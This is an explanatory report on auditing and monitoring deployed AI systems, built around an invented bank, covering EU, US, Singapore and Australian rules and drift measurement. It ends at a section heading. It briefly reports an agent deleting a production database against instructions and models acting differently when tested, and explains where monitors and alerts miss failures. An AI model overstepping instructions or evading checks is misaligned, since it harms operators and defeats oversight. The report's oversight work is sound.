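# Monitoring and Auditing Deployed AI Systems: Audit Frequency, Output Sampling, Usage Logs and Adaptive Limits

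## What are audits, output sampling, usage logs and adaptive limits for?

Monitoring and auditing a deployed AI system means checking it while people use it, not only before its release. Organisations have four main ways to do this. An audit examines the system against stated criteria. Output sampling means checking a selection of the system's outputs. A usage log records who used the system and with what result. An adaptive limit caps what the system may do, or sets how often a person checks it, and changes with the system's record. Software engineers have long monitored ordinary programs in use, but *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the best practices, tested methods and even vocabulary for monitoring AI as still at an early stage. In medicine, only 9% of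 the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration included a plan for surveillance after deployment, according to a review cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025).

### Three kinds of system, and a bank that runs all of them

How to check an AI system depends on what it does. A traditional system is a predictive model that turns fixed inputs into a score, class or forecast. A generative system produces open-ended text, images or code for a person to read or use. An agent is a generative model that carries out a task over several steps by calling tools that act on other systems, so its output includes changes to databases or servers as well as text. Financial regulators draw similar lines. Rahmat Lim's *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* reports that Singapore's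 toolkit for financial firms names traditional, generative and agentic AI. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* notes that US guidance on bank models excludes generative and agentic AI.

An invented bank with one system of each kind makes the differences concrete.

Its loan-scoring model takes an applicant's income, debts and payment history and returns a score, which the bank uses to grant or refuse credit. If the score is wrong, the bank may lend to someone who stops paying or turn away someone who would have repaid. Neither mistake looks odd on the day of the decision. Defaults take months or years to appear, and a wrongful refusal may never be discovered because nobody can see how the applicant would have behaved. Rao and colleagues cite research which found that the correct answers needed to check a deployed model often arrive late,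 cost a lot to obtain or do not exist.

The support chatbot gives customers 100,000 answers a day, and its failures are fluent but false statements, such as the wrong fee for repaying a mortgage early. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists a similar public incident, in which a New York City government chatbot gave illegal business advice. A customer who knows the right fee may complain within minutes, but one who doesn't will act on the wrong figure, and the bank will hear about it only when the bill arrives, if at all. If one answer in a thousand is wrong, the chatbot misinforms 100 customers a day. Complaints are a poor way to count them, and participants in NIST's workshops expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were already unhappy.

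The IT agent makes 10,000 runs a day. A run is everything an agent does on one task, from the instruction to the last action. For example, when an employee asks for access to a shared folder, the agent looks up the employee's role, changes the permission and closes the ticket. Staff would notice within minutes if the agent deleted a production database, as the coding company Replit's assistant did against instructions in another case on Rabanser and colleagues' list. But a permission granted to the wrong person can go unnoticed until an intruder or an auditor finds it. In both cases, the damage is done before anyone discovers the mistake. Singapore's regulator accepts that agents work too fast for people to step in, and has proposed checkpoints that verify and record an action before the agent executes it, according to the trade publication Family Wealth Report.

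The provider that builds or supplies an AI system and the deployer that uses it may share the work of monitoring it. The bank is both provider and deployer of its loan model, which it built itself. For its chatbot and agent, it rents a language model from an AI laboratory, which can see faults that appear across all its customers but knows little about mortgage fees. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) describes a similar division in the health sector, where developers track the product's stability and its algorithm's drift, while the hospitals or firms that adopt it monitor safety in the daily workflow and patterns of use.

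### Why testing before release is not enough

The bank should test all three systems before it switches them on, but good test results only partly carry over to real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this shortfall the "evaluation gap". In one example relevant to customer service, researchers adjusted language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a user's mistaken belief or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed. In a medical setting, models with strong benchmark results were used in more than 300,000 real interactions, and some of their responses were unsafe or ambiguous. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, so they may behave differently in real use.

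A generative system may also answer the same question differently each time, so a passed test shows only one of several possible results. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* by running agents five times on each task under identical settings. On 50 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional assignments, between 18% and 46% of tasks, depending on the model, had results in more than one band (fail, partial credit or pass). On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line tasks, the range was 27.3% to 42.4% for models including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Of 180 recorded passes on Terminal-Bench, 68 did not hold across the five runs.

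These tasks are hard, and results should vary less on an easier one such as a password reset. Claude Sonnet 4.6's results barely varied on the typical task but varied widely on a minority of tasks. The estimate of instability also depends on the sample. One round of repeats with that model found 25.3% of 87 tasks unstable, and another found 46% of 50 tasks taken from the same set.

Rabanser and colleagues measured this property in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. If an agent succeeds on a task in a share *p* of its runs, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². This is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36. Average consistency was low across the models, even though the researchers set the "temperature", which controls randomness in word choice, to zero wherever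 they could. Rewording a request without changing its meaning also changed the results, for some models much more than others. They conclude that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant whose work a person checks, but unacceptable working on its own. At the bank's volume, a 90% success rate would mean 1,000 failed runs a day.

A system can also get worse after a fair test because the conditions it operates in change. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) point to data that shift over time, users who change their behaviour in response to the system's outputs, and uses that nobody planned. Drift is the usual term for a change in a system's inputs, or in how they relate to correct outputs, that can make the system less accurate. If interest rates double, an income that used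 to cover a loan comfortably may no longer do so, but the bank's model will still score it the same way.

Sometimes the provider causes the change. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, got worse in spring 2026 while the underlying models stayed the same. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the agent's default amount of reasoning to make it faster. Internal tests had shown only a slight loss of quality, but users disliked the change, and the company reversed it on 7 April. An update on 26 March introduced a bug that wiped the agent's earlier reasoning at every turn once a session had been idle for over an hour. A bank renting such a product would have seen its agent become forgetful without having changed any settings. The bug got past human and automated code review, several layers of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff, and lasted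 15 days. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to write more briefly, which had shown no problems in weeks of testing. A broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the instruction after four days. At first, complaints were hard to distinguish from normal user feedback, and Anthropic's own evaluations did not reproduce the problems. The company credits users' reports with leading it to them.

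### What each instrument can and cannot show

An audit is a bounded examination in which people who do not run the system check it against stated criteria and report a finding. It can cover things that outputs do not reveal, such as how the bank chose its training data, or whether the staff who must approve risky actions actually read them. How much auditors can examine depends on their access. Vadlamani and colleagues distinguish internal teams, who can inspect the model and its training data, from third-party auditors, who work with documents and controlled tests, and from outside researchers, who can usually only send inputs and see the outputs. A finding applies to the system as it was when audited, so an audit of Claude Code in February would have been out of date by 5 March.

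An audit's findings also depend on its criteria. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the dispute over COMPAS, a tool for estimating the risk that a defendant in the US will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool more often wrongly marked Black defendants as likely to reoffend. Its developer replied that a given score meant the same level of risk in each racial group. They were judging the same system by different standards of fairness. The bank's loan model could likewise pass an audit under one of these standards and fail under the other.

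Output sampling means checking a selection of a system's outputs or runs, either to estimate how often the whole set contains failures or to find them. Reviewers who draw chatbot answers at random can estimate how many of the 100,000 are wrong. Checking only suspicious answers catches more bad ones per hour but doesn't show how common they are. A small random sample can easily miss rare failures. Sampling also depends on a grader that can recognize failures, either an employee or a model judge, which is a language model that grades another model's outputs. Without the correct mortgage fee, for example, a grader will pass an answer that gives the wrong one.

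A usage log is a stored record of who used a system, when, for what and with what result. For an agent, the useful unit is the trace, the ordered record of one run with its inputs, tool calls, results and approvals. Logs let the bank reconstruct an incident and judge how common complaints are. A dozen complaints about mortgage fees are more worrying if 50 customers asked about them than if 5,000 did. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that information about exposure, failures and operating conditions may be impossible to recover if nobody collected it from the start. But a log of 100,000 answers does not mark which ones were false or show what happened to the customer afterwards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists data on impacts and incidents separately from the two kinds of usage data used in monitoring, which are data about a model's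 integration and data from individual applications. Logs can also threaten users' privacy, and they are fragmented when a system is spread over many machines. The IT agent leaves entries in the ticket system, the staff directory and the servers it touches, and somebody has to combine them.

Unlike audits, output sampling and usage logs, which describe a system, adaptive limits restrain it. An adaptive limit is a cap on what a system may do, or a rate of human checking, that changes by a set rule according to the system's record. The bank might let its agent restart test servers alone, extend that to live servers after a long clean stretch, and require approval for every action again after one serious error. This restricts the damage while evidence builds up. But the record contains only the failures that somebody detected, so an agent that hands out wrong permissions unnoticed will be given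 more freedom. Adaptive limits therefore depend on the quality of the sampling and logging that supply the record.

At the bank, the instruments would do the following work:

| | Loan model (traditional) | Support chatbot (generative) | IT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Audit** | Accuracy and fairness across groups of applicants; quality of data and documents | Fit between answers and bank policy; competence of the graders | Permissions, approvals and completeness of traces |
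| **Output sampling** | Comparison of scores with repayments once known; closer review of odd cases | Grading of a random share of answers, plus suspicious ones | Review of whole runs, including the steps before the final message |
| **Usage log** | Inputs, score, decision and model version | User, time, subject and answer, within privacy limits | Trace of each run |
| **Adaptive limit** | Range of scores that staff must decide by hand | Subjects open to the chatbot; share of answers checked | Actions allowed without approval |

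### Where monitoring ends and auditing begins

Monitoring is the measurement of a system in use, whether continuous or at intervals. Rao and colleagues define it about as broadly, as any type of measurement, which would include a yearly audit. Vadlamani and colleagues instead rename NIST's categories of monitoring as types of audit and call for continuous auditing. The *International AI Safety Report* describes audits as formal internal or external reviews of a model's performance and impacts or of an organisation's compliance.

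Independence and a formal finding distinguish audits from monitoring better than frequency does. The chatbot team is monitoring when it reads 200 answers every morning, even though people do this by hand. The bank's internal audit department is auditing when it checks whether the team read those answers and acted on what it found. The distinction matters in practice because, as a participant in one of NIST's workshops asked, it is unclear how far anyone can trust compliance monitoring that an organisation does on itself.

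Those workshops are the basis of NIST AI 800-4, as Rao and colleagues' publication of March 2026 is numbered. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation began with 23 papers and a draft list of categories, then held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one for 33 federal experts, one for 26 experts from universities, civil society and industry, and one for 157 members of a larger consortium. (These figures add up to 216, though an appendix speaks of over 250.) The review grew to 87 papers, none later than June 2025, and two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme. Six categories of monitoring came out of this:

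- functionality: whether the system still works as intended;
- operations: whether the service stays up across its infrastructure;
- human factors: whether people get good quality from it and can understand it;
- security: whether it withstands attack and misuse;
- compliance: whether it meets laws and other rules;
- large-scale impacts: whether it serves human flourishing.

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature, while security made up a smaller share. This may mean that researchers have neglected practitioners' concerns.

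The exercise gathered opinions and did not test any method. The hosts took notes instead of recording, and the literature falls well short of covering the agents now in use. The exercise is still valuable as a record of what practitioners had not settled, because the gaps are so basic. Participants asked how to balance automated and human checks, and "What is the difference between monitoring and an audit?" They also had no agreed schedule, and asked whether the calendar, events or both should set it, and whether "continuous" really means continuous. No single schedule could suit the bank. A daily check of the loan model's accuracy would have almost no new data, since repayments take months to come in, while a monthly check of the IT agent could come 300,000 runs too late.

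## What do laws and official guidance require?

Laws answer few of the questions that NIST's workshop participants raised about how often to check an AI system. The European Union's AI Act sets a minimum time for keeping logs and deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but lets each organisation decide how much monitoring its system needs. California, New York and Illinois regulate the companies that train the most advanced models, and Illinois will require a yearly audit from 2028. Guidance on AI agents from Singapore and Australia calls for continuous monitoring but gives no schedule.

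### Which of the bank's systems the EU AI Act covers

Most of the Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws (listed in Annex I of the Act) or a safety component of one, or if it serves a purpose listed in Annex III. Annex III covers areas including employment, education, law enforcement, migration, essential services and the administration of justice (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). Systems that assess a person's creditworthiness are high-risk (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026), so the Act's duties will apply to the bank's loan model.

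They will probably not apply to the other two systems. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025) reproduces a European Commission presentation to EU governments that gives customer-service chatbots as an example of AI that is not high-risk. Resetting passwords and opening shared folders also fall outside the areas above, although an agent that sorted job applicants would fall within them.

Whether a system is high-risk under the Act depends on its use, not its technology. A system built on a language model would be high-risk if the bank used it to score loan applicants, but not if the bank used it to explain mortgage fees. The Act's monitoring duties therefore apply to the most predictable of the bank's three systems, and not to the one that can change permissions on live servers.

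### Event logs and how long to keep them

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk AI system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, and must support monitoring by both the provider and the deployer. The article lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

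A bank that uses a loan model must work out from the three purposes what its logs should contain. It would need to record the inputs and the model version as well as the scores, because an analyst with only the scores could not tell whether a jump in refusals came from different applicants or from a new version of the model.

Both the provider and the deployer must keep the logs they control for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" and for at least six months. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19* gives the rule for providers, and the European Commission's *Article 26* gives the matching rule for deployers. Because the duty covers only logs "under their control", a deployer that rents a system running on the provider's servers has nothing to keep if it never holds the logs. An investigator will then have to ask the provider for them.

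Six months is a short time to keep logs for a credit system. If the loan model approves a borrower on 1 March 2028 and the borrower stops paying a year later, a bank that deleted its logs after six months could not compare the default with the original score. The retention period must suit the system's purpose, which suggests a longer one for credit. Other laws, particularly data protection law, may also change the period. Banks and other financial institutions must keep the logs as part of their records under EU financial services law, so the bank will probably use the retention period that applies to those records.

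### Monitoring by the deployer and the provider

A deployer must monitor a high-risk system "on the basis of the instructions for use", which the provider writes. The deployer's duty is therefore only as specific as those instructions, which might call for a monthly comparison of approval rates or just advise watching for unusual results. The bank built its own loan model, so it would be following its own instructions. Article 26 also treats a financial institution as having met this duty if it complies with the internal governance rules of financial services law.

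Other parts of Article 26 are more concrete. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If it controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to believe that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. This resembles an adaptive limit with only two settings, on and off. Article 26 does not provide for intermediate steps, such as sending more loan decisions to staff after a moderate rise in errors, but the bank can add them.

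The provider has the broader duty. Under the European Commission's *Article 72*, it must set up a "post-market monitoring" system, which tracks the product after its sale or first use. The provider must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse performance data throughout the AI system's lifetime to judge whether it still meets the Act's requirements. Waiting for complaints would not satisfy this duty. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. For the loan model, the bank would have to find out which borrowers repaid and whether the model was still accurate.

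Article 72 requires monitoring to be "proportionate" to the technology and its risks, but sets no interval, sample size or error threshold. It does require a written monitoring plan as part of the system's technical documentation, and an authority can check the monitoring against that plan. For example, a bank that promised quarterly reviews but carried out only one a year would have broken its own plan.

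Checking for discrimination is also difficult because the bank may not be allowed to use data on applicants' ethnic origin. A 2026 amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets providers of high-risk systems process such sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic data, would be inadequate, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

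Companies have found it hard to put these duties into daily practice. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, write that the Act offers "limited operational guidance". They worked with developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn the Act's technical requirements, including the one on logs, into a checklist of questions. They have not yet measured whether the checklist improves compliance.

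A company that builds a recruitment system on another company's language model is legally responsible for the system, but may lack the technical information needed to show that it complies. The Act tries to close this gap by requiring a written agreement in which the supplier commits to providing the necessary information, access and help. The bank would need such an agreement if it rebuilt its loan scoring on another company's model. The agreement should cover notice of updates, because a supplier's changes can reach customers who have altered nothing themselves, as happened with Claude Code in spring 2026.

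### Deadlines for reporting serious incidents

The Act is most exact about what happens after something goes wrong. A serious incident is a malfunction or other event that leads to one of four kinds of harm, which a recital reproduced by Springlex (2024) lists:

- death or serious damage to health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
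- serious damage to property or the environment.

The provider must report a serious incident as soon as it has established that the AI system caused it, or probably did. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, the report is generally due within 15 days of the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of EU law. A provider that needs more time may send an incomplete report first. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

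Suppose the bank's analysts notice on 3 May 2028 that the loan model refuses applicants from one ethnic group far more often than others with similar finances. On 10 May they trace the difference to how the model uses postcodes. If the pattern breaches EU law against discrimination, the bank must report it that day. If the analysis had taken longer, the bank would still have had to report by 18 May. The bank must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. Until it has informed the authorities, its investigation may not alter the model in a way that could obscure the cause.

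The deadline for reporting an incident starts only once somebody knows about it. No single refusal shows discrimination, so a bank that never compares outcomes across groups may never have anything to report. The reporting duty therefore depends on the vaguer duty to monitor under Article 72.

Guidance on reporting is also late. The European Commission was due to issue it by August 2025 but published only a draft, with a reporting form, that September, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*. The Commission still had not issued the final version when the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed the timetable, after the amendment was published in July 2026. By then, only a few member states had notified the Commission of their official contact points for the Act.

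### What the 2026 Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. The start date for Annex III systems, such as the loan model, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products under Annex I, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Future of Privacy Forum attributes the decision partly to delays in the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance.

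The postponement directly covers the rules on classification, logs and deployers. It does not directly cover Articles 72 and 73, which are in a different chapter and formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, but those articles have no practical effect yet. The Commission explained when it presented its proposal that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, so nobody is yet subject to the duties that depend on them. The final law keeps that structure. A bank that discovered discrimination in its loan model today would have no duty to report it under Article 73, though other laws might still apply.

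Many systems already in use will stay outside the rules after 2027, because a system that enters service before the new date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the bank's loan model is running in November 2027 and the bank does not significantly change its design, the Act's monitoring duties will not apply to it. The clause does not specify whether retraining the same model on newer data is a significant change, which matters for credit models because lenders need to refit them as the economy shifts. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

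The Omnibus also weakened the rules on the monitoring plan. The original Act called for a binding template, but the Commission must now issue guidance that includes a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties reach Annex III systems. Providers may depart from this template if their plan still satisfies Article 72. This flexibility helps a bank that already monitors its models under financial rules, and Article 72 lets the bank add the new elements to its existing plan if the protection is equivalent. But a minimum set of checks, which a binding template could have required of every provider, will only be recommended.

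Enforcement became more centralised. The Commission's AI Office will supervise most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and will receive their serious-incident reports. It can inspect premises, appoint independent auditors and order a company to keep data. But it chooses when to use these powers, and none of the five articles on logs, monitoring and incidents requires a periodic audit.

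### State laws on frontier developers in the US

The US state laws (California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315) regulate developers of "frontier" models, the most advanced general-purpose ones. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, which Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes as those with annual revenue above $500 million. The bank trains no such model, so the laws affect it only through the laboratory that supplies its chatbot and agent. Traditional models fall under other rules, such as US guidance for banks and New York City's law on bias audits of hiring tools.

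All three laws require covered developers to publish and follow a safety framework, a document that sets out how they manage catastrophic risks. A version of the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* that the state senate passed defined such a risk as one that could contribute, through a single incident of certain kinds, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. The harm from a chatbot that misquotes mortgage fees to 100 customers a day is far below that threshold.

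California's law has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York. Illinois also set a 72-hour deadline, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the police or another public safety authority within 24 hours, according to a summary by the technology reseller Carahsoft (2026).

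The Illinois law, signed in July 2026, takes effect in stages. Incident reporting and whistleblower protections begin on 1 January 2027. The duties to have a safety framework and an audit begin on 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York has the same maximums, while California's maximum is $1 million.

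Only Illinois requires an independent audit. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to check whether it has complied with the law's section on safety frameworks. According to DLA Piper, the auditor must report on the developer's compliance, recommend improvements, and assess internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The law also requires the auditor to have suitable experience and gives it access to all the material it needs.

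The audit has two limits. Developers write their own frameworks, so an auditor could find that a company had faithfully followed a weak one. And the public will see only a redacted report and a summary. The developer decides what to remove to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The state also receives the redacted version, and the law gives it no explicit right to the full one. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, so the report should still exist if there is a later investigation or lawsuit.

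A good audit report would give the bank some evidence that its supplier manages severe risks as promised, but no information about mortgage fees or folder permissions. DLA Piper leaves open how much the published reports will affect companies that build on the audited models.

Other US lawmakers are considering similar audits. Two members of Congress, one from each party, have released a draft "Great American AI Act" under which the federal government would license the organisations that audit large frontier developers. Virginia has passed a law directing officials to study whether such a scheme is feasible, but neither measure requires an audit yet.

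### Guidance for agents in Singapore and Australia

Singapore and Australia have addressed AI agents directly, in guidance rather than statutes. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published the current version of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), version 1.5, on 20 May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA is separate from the financial regulator that issued the toolkit for banks. Its framework recommends what organisations "should" do and contains no penalties, and IMDA calls it a living document. A bank in Singapore could ignore it without breaking the law, although a court or regulator might later ask why.

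The framework recommends logging what agents do and monitoring them continuously after deployment, so that organisations can step in while a failure is happening, find its cause afterwards, and audit the system "at regular intervals". Organisations should prioritise high-risk actions, such as financial transactions and changes to database records. They should also decide in advance which events trigger an alert and how to respond. At the bank, a burst of repeated tool calls might wait for a scheduled review, while an attempt to open a restricted server would halt the agent until a person had reviewed the attempt. Records of failures should be impossible to delete, but the recommendations on monitoring don't specify how long to keep them.

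IMDA accepts that people cannot watch every run. At 10,000 runs a day, one person spending a minute on each would need almost seven days of nonstop reading to review one day's runs. The framework therefore relies on automated alerts, with some human review in proportion to the risk. It also recommends checking the human reviewers, for example by tracking how often they overrule the agent and how quickly they respond, since someone who approves every request within two seconds is probably not reading them.

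Under the framework, changes to an agent should lead to a new review. A minor change, such as rewording a prompt, may need only a light review, while an update to the underlying model may need a full one. That division could mislead, because the instruction that made Claude Code worse in April 2026 was only a change of wording.

Australia's guidance is worded more strictly, but it is addressed to public bodies, so it does not bind a private bank. The Digital Transformation Agency, which sets technology standards for the federal government, has written an addendum on AI agents to the government's technical standard for AI. Under the addendum, government agencies "must" continuously monitor individual agents and how they interact with their environment.

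The addendum follows this requirement with many things that monitoring "may include", such as whether an agent stays within its permissions, whether its goals drift, how it uses its tools and memory, and whether it conflicts with other agents. A second provision, which agencies "should" follow, recommends a "control tower", a central system that shows which agents are running, what they cost and what risks they pose.

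Neither document defines "continuous". An organisation that records every run and sends automatic alerts could claim to monitor continuously even if no employee read a complete trace. Another might make the same claim because it assigns a team to read traces all day. The two would detect different failures. An alert can catch an attempt to enter a forbidden server, but it may miss a case where the agent gives the wrong person a permission it is allowed to grant.

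### No required sampling rate

None of the laws and guidance above sets a sampling rate. The bank could grade 20 chatbot answers a day or 2,000 without breaching a numerical minimum. The Act requires monitoring of the loan model but doesn't specify what share of its decisions to check.

A single sampling percentage would not suit every organisation. A 1% sample would give the bank 1,000 chatbot answers and 100 agent runs to check each day, but a small lender that makes 500 loan decisions a year would check only five. Five decisions would reveal almost nothing about the lender's error rate, while 1,000 answers a day might be more than the bank needs. But without a set percentage, an organisation can check very little and call it proportionate, and an authority has no clear standard to enforce. A rule could avoid both problems by requiring organisations to state how large an error rate their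 checks could miss, but none of these documents contains such a requirement.

The fixed numbers concern the keeping of records, the reporting of incidents and, in Illinois, the yearly audit:

| Instrument | Required frequency, deadline or retention | Who owes it | Date it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, Article 12** | Automatic logging throughout the system's lifetime | Provider of a high-risk system | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
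| **EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26** | Logs kept for at least six months; financial institutions keep them with their financial-law records | Provider and deployer | Same dates |
| **EU AI Act, Article 26** | Monitoring according to the instructions for use; no fixed interval | Deployer | Same dates |
| **EU AI Act, Article 72** | "Proportionate" monitoring under a written plan; no fixed interval | Provider | Formally 2 August 2026; in practice, same dates as above |
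| **EU AI Act, Article 73** | Serious incidents within 15 days; 10 days for a death; two days for critical infrastructure or widespread infringements | Provider | Formally 2 August 2026; in practice, same dates as above |
| **California SB 53** | Critical safety incidents within 15 days | Frontier developers | 1 January 2026 |
| **New York RAISE Act** | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2027 |
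| **Illinois SB 315, incidents** | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Frontier developers | 1 January 2027 |
| **Illinois SB 315, audits** | Independent audit every year; full report kept while the developer deploys a frontier model, plus five years | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2028 |
| **Singapore's agent framework** | Continuous monitoring and audits at "regular intervals" | Organisations that deploy agents (voluntary) | Published 20 May 2026; no compliance date |
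| **Australia's agent addendum** | Continuous monitoring; no fixed interval | Australian government agencies | Already published |

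## How are traditional predictive models monitored?

A computer can compare every applicant's data and score with earlier ones using very little computation, so the bank does not need to choose a sampling rate for its loan model. But the bank learns only months later whether a score was right. Lenders therefore look for changes in the inputs and scores straight away, and later compare the predictions with what borrowers did.

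### Setting a baseline

Monitoring starts before the model goes into use, because the bank needs a baseline for comparing later results. During validation, when the bank checks whether the model performs as expected, it records how applicants' incomes, debts and scores are distributed, how many entries are missing, and what default rate the model predicts for each score range.

The lender also tests the model on borrowers whose records were not used to build it. US bank regulators describe two such tests in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Out-of-sample testing uses other borrowers, and out-of-time testing uses data from another period. Out-of-time testing is usually harder to pass, since a model built on borrowers from 2021 may fit other 2021 borrowers well but misjudge those from 2023.

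The baseline affects every later alarm. If the bank uses a boom year, ordinary applicants will look like drift. The bank should also decide at this stage how large a change will trigger an investigation and who will carry it out. If it waits until the results are in, staff can excuse each bad month. The US guidance refers to performance thresholds but leaves each bank to set its own.

### Changes in applicants and changes in risk

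Drift takes two forms. In data drift, also called covariate shift, the mix of loan applicants changes. In concept drift, applicants with the same income and debts become more or less likely to repay.

Suppose the bank receives 1,000 applications a month and, for simplicity, lends to everyone at different interest rates. At validation, 50% of applicants fall into the low-risk score band, 30% into the medium band and 20% into the high-risk band. The model predicts that 2% of the low-risk band, 5% of the medium band and 15% of the high-risk band will default within a year. That makes 10, 15 and 30 defaults, or 55 in all.

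In one scenario, a competitor wins some of the safest customers, and the mix becomes 40%, 30% and 30%. The model now predicts 68 defaults, and 68 borrowers default. The bank has a riskier set of customers and may want to lend less, but its model is still accurate.

In another scenario, the mix stays the same, but rising interest rates strain borrowers in the medium band, and 10% of them default instead of 5%. The model still predicts 55 defaults, but 70 borrowers default. Total defaults are almost the same in the two scenarios, but the model is wrong only in the second. A check on inputs and scores would detect the first change but miss the second.

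Such checks are still worth running because they can be done before outcomes are known. If a data supplier starts sending income before tax instead of after tax, applicants will look richer and the model will score them too favourably. The bank can see the jump in recorded income on the first day, long before anyone defaults.

### The population stability index

Lenders commonly measure a shift in scores with the population stability index (PSI). The analyst divides the scores into bands and compares the share of applicants in each band with its share at the baseline:

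PSI = Σ (*a* − *b*) × ln(*a* / *b*)

Here *b* is a band's share at the baseline, *a* is its share now, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ means that the analyst adds up the results for all bands. The index is zero if no share has changed. For the bank's first scenario, the calculation runs as follows:

| Score band | Share at validation | Share now | *a* − *b* | ln(*a* / *b*) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
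| **Low risk** | 50% | 40% | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| **Medium risk** | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **High risk** | 20% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| **Total** | | | | | **0.063** |

By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a moderate change worth investigating, and above 0.25 means a major change that requires action. The bank's PSI of 0.06 therefore counts as little change, even though the share of high-risk applicants has risen by half and the bank should expect 24% more defaults. Even if that share had doubled to 40%, with only 30% of applicants left in the low-risk band, the PSI would be only 0.24, still in the moderate range.

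These thresholds are a rule of thumb from the credit-scoring industry. They are not based on a chosen false-alarm rate or the cost of missing a change, and they do not adjust for sample size. When nothing has changed, chance alone produces an average PSI of about (*k* − 1) × (1/*n* + 1/*m*), where *k* is the number of bands and *n* and *m* are the numbers of applicants in the two samples. With ten bands, a baseline of 10,000 applicants and a month with only 100, that average is 0.09, so a small lender would often cross the 0.1 threshold by chance. For the bank, with three bands and 1,000 applicants a month, the average is 0.002. Its PSI of 0.063 is almost 30 times as large, so the shift is real even though the thresholds class it as "stable".

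The result also depends on how the analyst draws the bands. If the bank merged the medium and high-risk bands, the same shift would give a PSI of 0.04. The index does not show direction either. A move from 40%, 30% and 30% back to 50%, 30% and 20% would also give 0.063, although the applicants would have become safer. Scores can also stay the same when changes in the inputs offset each other, for example when incomes and debts rise together. The bank should therefore calculate the index for the main inputs as well as the score, and check the share of applicants in each band before interpreting the index. A sensible threshold for this model would be based on the bank's own figures, such as the rise in expected defaults that would require it to act.

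### How late outcomes delay the discovery of errors

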